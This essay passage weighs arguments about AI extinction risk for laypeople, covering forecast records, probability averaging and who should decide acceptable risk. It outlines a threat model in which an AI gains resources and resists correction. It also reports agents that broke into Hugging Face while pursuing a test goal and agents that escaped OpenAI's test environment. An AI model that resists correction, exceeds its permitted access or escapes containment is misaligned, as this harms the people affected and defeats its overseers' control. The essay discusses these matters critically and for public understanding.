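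Swoboda and colleagues set out a version that doesn't depend on machines having feelings:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
2. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so an AI is likely to pursue them.
3. An AI that can improve itself may become far more capable than people.
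4. When people notice that it isn't doing what they meant, it resists being corrected.
5. By then it can outwit them.

A reader can dispute any of these steps. The third, for example, assumes that self-improvement won't soon run into limits. But the resemblance to a film doesn't show that any step is false.

People are also bad at imagining disasters they haven't experienced. Yudkowsky cites research showing that many people who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. A few years ago, the attack on the Hugging Face website by hundreds of cooperating AI agents would have sounded like fiction.

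It is still reasonable to start by assigning a lower probability to something that has no precedent. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than AI doom. Pandemics have killed millions of people and AI hasn't, so a layperson can fairly ask for more evidence about AI, as long as she hasn't decided in advance that no evidence would be enough.

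Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim, made by some of these critics, that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. Even if the warnings do distract people, that would be a reason to spend less time on them, but it wouldn't show that extinction is less likely.

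### Disasters that did not come

*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology are well-known examples. The habit of expecting too much from computers is even older. In 1843, about a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer, Ada Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of what the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that existed only as a design, could do.

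How much these failures matter depends on how confident the new warning is. Suppose experts had predicted 20 disasters and none of them happened:

| Share of such warnings that come true in the long run | Chance of 20 false alarms in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |

The figures assume that the warnings are independent. A record like this would be strong evidence against anyone who called the next disaster practically certain. It would be weak evidence against someone who gave it a 5% chance, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, because events with a 5% chance usually don't happen.

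The same reasoning applies to forecasts that people can soon check. Wennerberg quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who in November 2026 put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. This left an 80% chance of a normal year, so if the year passes normally, the likelihood ratio in favour of someone who saw no danger at all would be only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, though newspapers may call the forecast a false alarm. If Shlegeris made the same forecast every year for ten years and nothing happened, the ratio would be about 9, which would give his readers good reason to stop listening.

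Every past warning of human extinction was bound to look false, since nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Some other warnings turn out false because people act on them. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst and the owner repairs it in response, the warning was useful even though the dam never burst.

Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve, for example at mathematics and programming. Their record is therefore a reason to trust their confidence less, but not to assume that the truth will always be less dramatic than they expect.

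### AI that makes simple mistakes

Someone whose chatbot has just made up a train timetable may find it hard to believe that AI could defeat humanity. This doubt has some basis, because a plan to take over the world would presumably have many steps, and small error rates compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step plan without a mistake only 37% of the time.

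A reader commenting on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by the philosopher Richard Chappell, made a more technical case for scepticism. The reader argued that today's models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently, and that larger models of the same kind won't fix this. On this view, simple mistakes are signs of a missing ability rather than faults that the next version will remove.

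Everyday use gives people good evidence about the product they use, but much weaker evidence about the most capable systems, partly because the public often can't use them. For example, an unreleased model wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, and everyday use of a free chatbot would not have revealed what that model could do.

A system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier. In 2026, METR found that an early version of Mythos succeeded at three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, which means it failed one time in five. A user who sees the failures and an engineer who sees the successes can describe the same system differently and both be accurate.

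An AI system's unreliability protects people less if the system can keep trying. If 300 agents each had an independent 1% chance of breaking into a computer, there would be a 95% chance of at least one succeeding. But a single failed attempt at a secret plan to seize power could alert everyone. The sceptic's point about long plans is therefore stronger against stories of a takeover than against warnings about hacking.

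The mistakes an AI system makes can also be dangerous. According to Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing the goal of a test. They were capable enough to break into a real company but didn't keep to what their makers wanted.

Many of those who warn of extinction, including Coxon, agree that present models can't cause it. They disagree with sceptics about later models, so how quickly models stop making mistakes matters more than the mistakes they make now. A sceptical layperson can test her doubt by writing down ten tasks that a chatbot gets wrong and trying them on the best available model every six months. If models still fail the same tasks after several new versions, her doubt has better support. If they start to get most of them right, she should give up her doubt or find new reasons for it.

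### Numbers that are guesses

The most careful of the four arguments comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has happened. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

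Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as scientists can with asteroid impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with her record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record can't help with very rare events. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably from Brier scores that the first forecaster is better, or about a hundred million with another common scoring method.

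Sceptics also argue that experts' estimates of extinction risk vary as much as guesses would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work, but they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a law against releasing AI models that anyone can download would disadvantage people who benefit from them, and officials should be able to give those people a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably make the danger worse.

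An obvious reply is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. A government that rejects a restriction because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits has assumed that the risk is below some level, even if nobody writes the number down. One reader of the essay made the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

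People who oppose restricting AI have a partial defence, which is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. A court can acquit a man without believing he is innocent, and a government could refuse to restrict AI without believing it is safe. But people accept the court's rule because they can live with some guilty people going free. Whether they could accept the same rule for AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A government could follow the rule without stating that probability, but the rule wouldn't protect anyone if the probability turned out to be high.

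Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against precise figures than against concern. It gives a layperson good reason to ignore the difference between estimates of 4% and 6%, but no reason to replace either with zero. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and also says it would be unwise to dismiss it, and those opinions are consistent.

### Doubting the optimists

Each of these arguments applies to reassurance as well as to warnings, so a layperson who uses them only against warnings isn't being sceptical. The promise that AI will cure every disease also sounds like science fiction. OpenAI thought its test environment was secure before its agents broke out of it. We learn as little about the most capable systems from a chatbot that has never harmed its user as from one that makes silly mistakes. Huang's estimate of a 0% chance of doom is as much a guess as Hinton's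 10%.

Some reassurances about AI are stronger than the evidence for them. The L.A. Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) relies on Michael Vermeer of RAND, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. But that also means nobody can be certain the assumptions are false. Vermeer and his colleagues were more careful than the headline, and wrote that threats of extinction "cannot be ruled out".

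Narrower reassurances do better. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, told readers that they needn't worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. He also wrote that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks. His claim covers one outcome over about four years, so accepting it does not by itself give a reader reason to feel calm about 2045 or about smaller disasters.

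Gulf News reports that RAND researchers concluded AI couldn't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision to launch. This is more useful to a layperson than a general promise of safety, because she learns which change should worry her.

### Combining three estimates

Someone who has tested the arguments on both sides may still want one number that combines her own doubts with expert opinion. The following example, which is only an illustration, uses rounded estimates from three groups: 0.4% from the tournament's superforecasters, 5% from AI researchers and 20% from the concerned group in the eight-week study. The groups answered different questions about different outcomes, so combining their answers doesn't produce a real estimate of anything.

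The plain average of the three probabilities is 8.5%. The main alternative is to average their log-odds. In base 10, odds of 1 to 10 have a log-odds of −1, odds of 1 to 100 have −2, and odds of 1 to 1,000 have −3, so each tenfold fall in the odds lowers the log-odds by 1. Any other base gives the same final answer.

| Group | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −2.40 |
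| AI researchers | 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| Concerned group | 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| Average | 8.5% | – | −1.43 |

A log-odds of −1.43 means odds of about 1 to 27, or a probability of 3.6%. This is less than half the plain average of the same three answers.

The methods diverge because they measure distance differently. On the ordinary scale, 0.4% is already less than half a percentage point from zero, so lowering it further hardly changes the plain average. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, that average would have fallen only from 8.5% to 8.3%. On the log-odds scale, one in a million is very far from 0.4%, and the combined figure would have fallen from 3.6% to about 0.2%.

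Suppose a layperson starts with a credence of 0.1% and gives the experts half the weight. Plain averaging takes her to 4.3%, halfway between 0.1% and 8.5%. On the log-odds scale, she starts at −3, and halfway between that and −1.43 is about −2.21, a credence of 0.6%.

Giving expert opinion half the weight is also a choice. One commenter on Chappell's essay argued that people should move somewhat towards the experts' view even when the experts' arguments seem weak, because anyone can misjudge an argument. Another replied that people who believe in alien visits have also studied their subject for years, which is no reason to move towards their view. The weight should therefore depend on whether the experts have shown skill at similar questions, and they haven't been able to show it on extinction.

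### When the method decides the answer

Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that costs 0.1% of everything at stake and would remove a tenth of the risk. If 1,000 units are at stake, the measure costs 1 unit. With a risk of 1%, the expected loss is 10 units, and removing a tenth of it saves 1 unit. The measure therefore saves more than it costs if the risk is above 1%.

The layperson's two answers are on opposite sides of that line. The measure is well worth buying at 4.3%, where it saves 4.3 units, but not at 0.6%, where it saves 0.6. Her evidence, doubts and respect for experts are the same in both cases, and only the method of averaging has changed.

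The averaging method also changes how much she has to trust the experts. To reach 1%, she would have to give them 11% of the weight with plain averaging, but 64% with log-odds.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends averaging probabilities directly when you think that one of several experts is right but can't tell which. If there is a one-in-three chance that the person who says 20% is the one who understands the danger, that possibility alone adds nearly 7 percentage points to the average, however small the other estimates are. Plain averages also fit decisions better, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability.

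Averaging experts' log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry each event should get a third, but averaging the log-odds gives each one about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

Several readers disagreed with the post. One imagined asking ten people for a lottery ticket's chance of winning. Nine say one in 100 million, and the tenth says one in ten. The plain average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the log-odds method gives about one in 20 million. Another reader simulated a group of experts, some of whom had seen more recent information than others. The log-odds method did better because the better-informed experts tended to give more extreme answers. He added that the method had also beaten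 plain averaging on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting website Metaculus.

That is useful evidence, but it comes from questions that have been answered, none of which was about human extinction. The lottery example also works because everybody knows roughly what the true odds are. Another reader imagined a case in which the outlier is the only person worth listening to. Ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence and give a minute probability, but the tenth looks the sequence up and finds that it belongs to the virus that causes Covid-19.

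For the layperson in the example, the choice may depend on where her own 0.1% came from:

| Her starting credence | Result with plain averaging | Result with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

If she can't say why she chose 0.1% rather than 1%, she should be reluctant to use log-odds, because that choice alone could determine whether the measure is worthwhile. Plain averaging has the opposite weakness, since it depends heavily on the highest estimate. A single group could nearly double the experts' average by raising its figure from 20% to 40%.

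In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI for an essay contest that had considered a range of 7% to 35%. He argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several powers of ten. A reader who saw only the 1.6% might think he had found new evidence of safety, when much of the difference could come from how he summarised the uncertainty.

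The safest course is to calculate the answer both ways. If the two answers agree, the choice of method doesn't matter. If they disagree, a cheaper measure may be worth its cost under both. A measure that cost 0.01% of what is at stake and removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, although they would want the measure to help even if the risk is negligible.

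The size of the reduction matters as much as the size of the risk. If the original measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10%, and neither of the layperson's answers would justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting development would increase the danger, no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify a restriction.

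Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. The chance of extinction would be lower than 1%, because humanity might survive the technology. If the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone once it arrived, the risk would be 0.1%. Research might still be worth paying for at that level of risk, but the measure in the example wouldn't be.

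### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are different tasks. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 2% chance of killing him, but she can't determine from medical knowledge alone whether ten years without pain are worth that risk to him. He might accept and another patient with the same disease might refuse, without either making a medical mistake.

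The argument for giving the public a say about AI is that researchers know more than other people about how models learn, but not about how to weigh faster cures against a small chance of losing everything, and everyone would bear that risk.

The usual objection is that acceptance depends on facts. If the patient mishears 2% as 20%, his refusal doesn't show how much risk he would accept. People can also hear the right number and misunderstand it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Getting the facts wrong could therefore lead the public to reject a risk it would otherwise accept, or the reverse.

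This objection shows that the public needs good information, but it doesn't show that experts should decide instead. The surgeon's knowledge gives her a duty to explain the operation, but she still needs the patient's consent to perform it. Experts can also be wrong about what the public wants. An engineer who assumes that everyone would accept a 1% risk of disaster for faster medical research is making a claim about other people's values, which she could check by asking them.

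The comparison with surgery is weaker in two respects. A surgeon can give her patient a reliable estimate of the risk, while AI experts' estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. The public therefore has to decide how cautious to be when experts disagree, which also depends partly on values. The second difference is that a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can opt out of a risk to all of humanity. A woman with an incurable disease might accept a 1% risk for a chance of a cure, while her healthy neighbour might not, and a vote would force one of them to live with the other's choice.

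Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of liberty doesn't settle that conflict. They ask how a government could justify restrictions to the people they would harm. The neighbour could likewise ask how a company can justify exposing her to a danger she never agreed to. To choose between these demands for justification, people have to decide whether the burden of proof should fall on those who would restrict AI or on those who would build it, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't settle that question.
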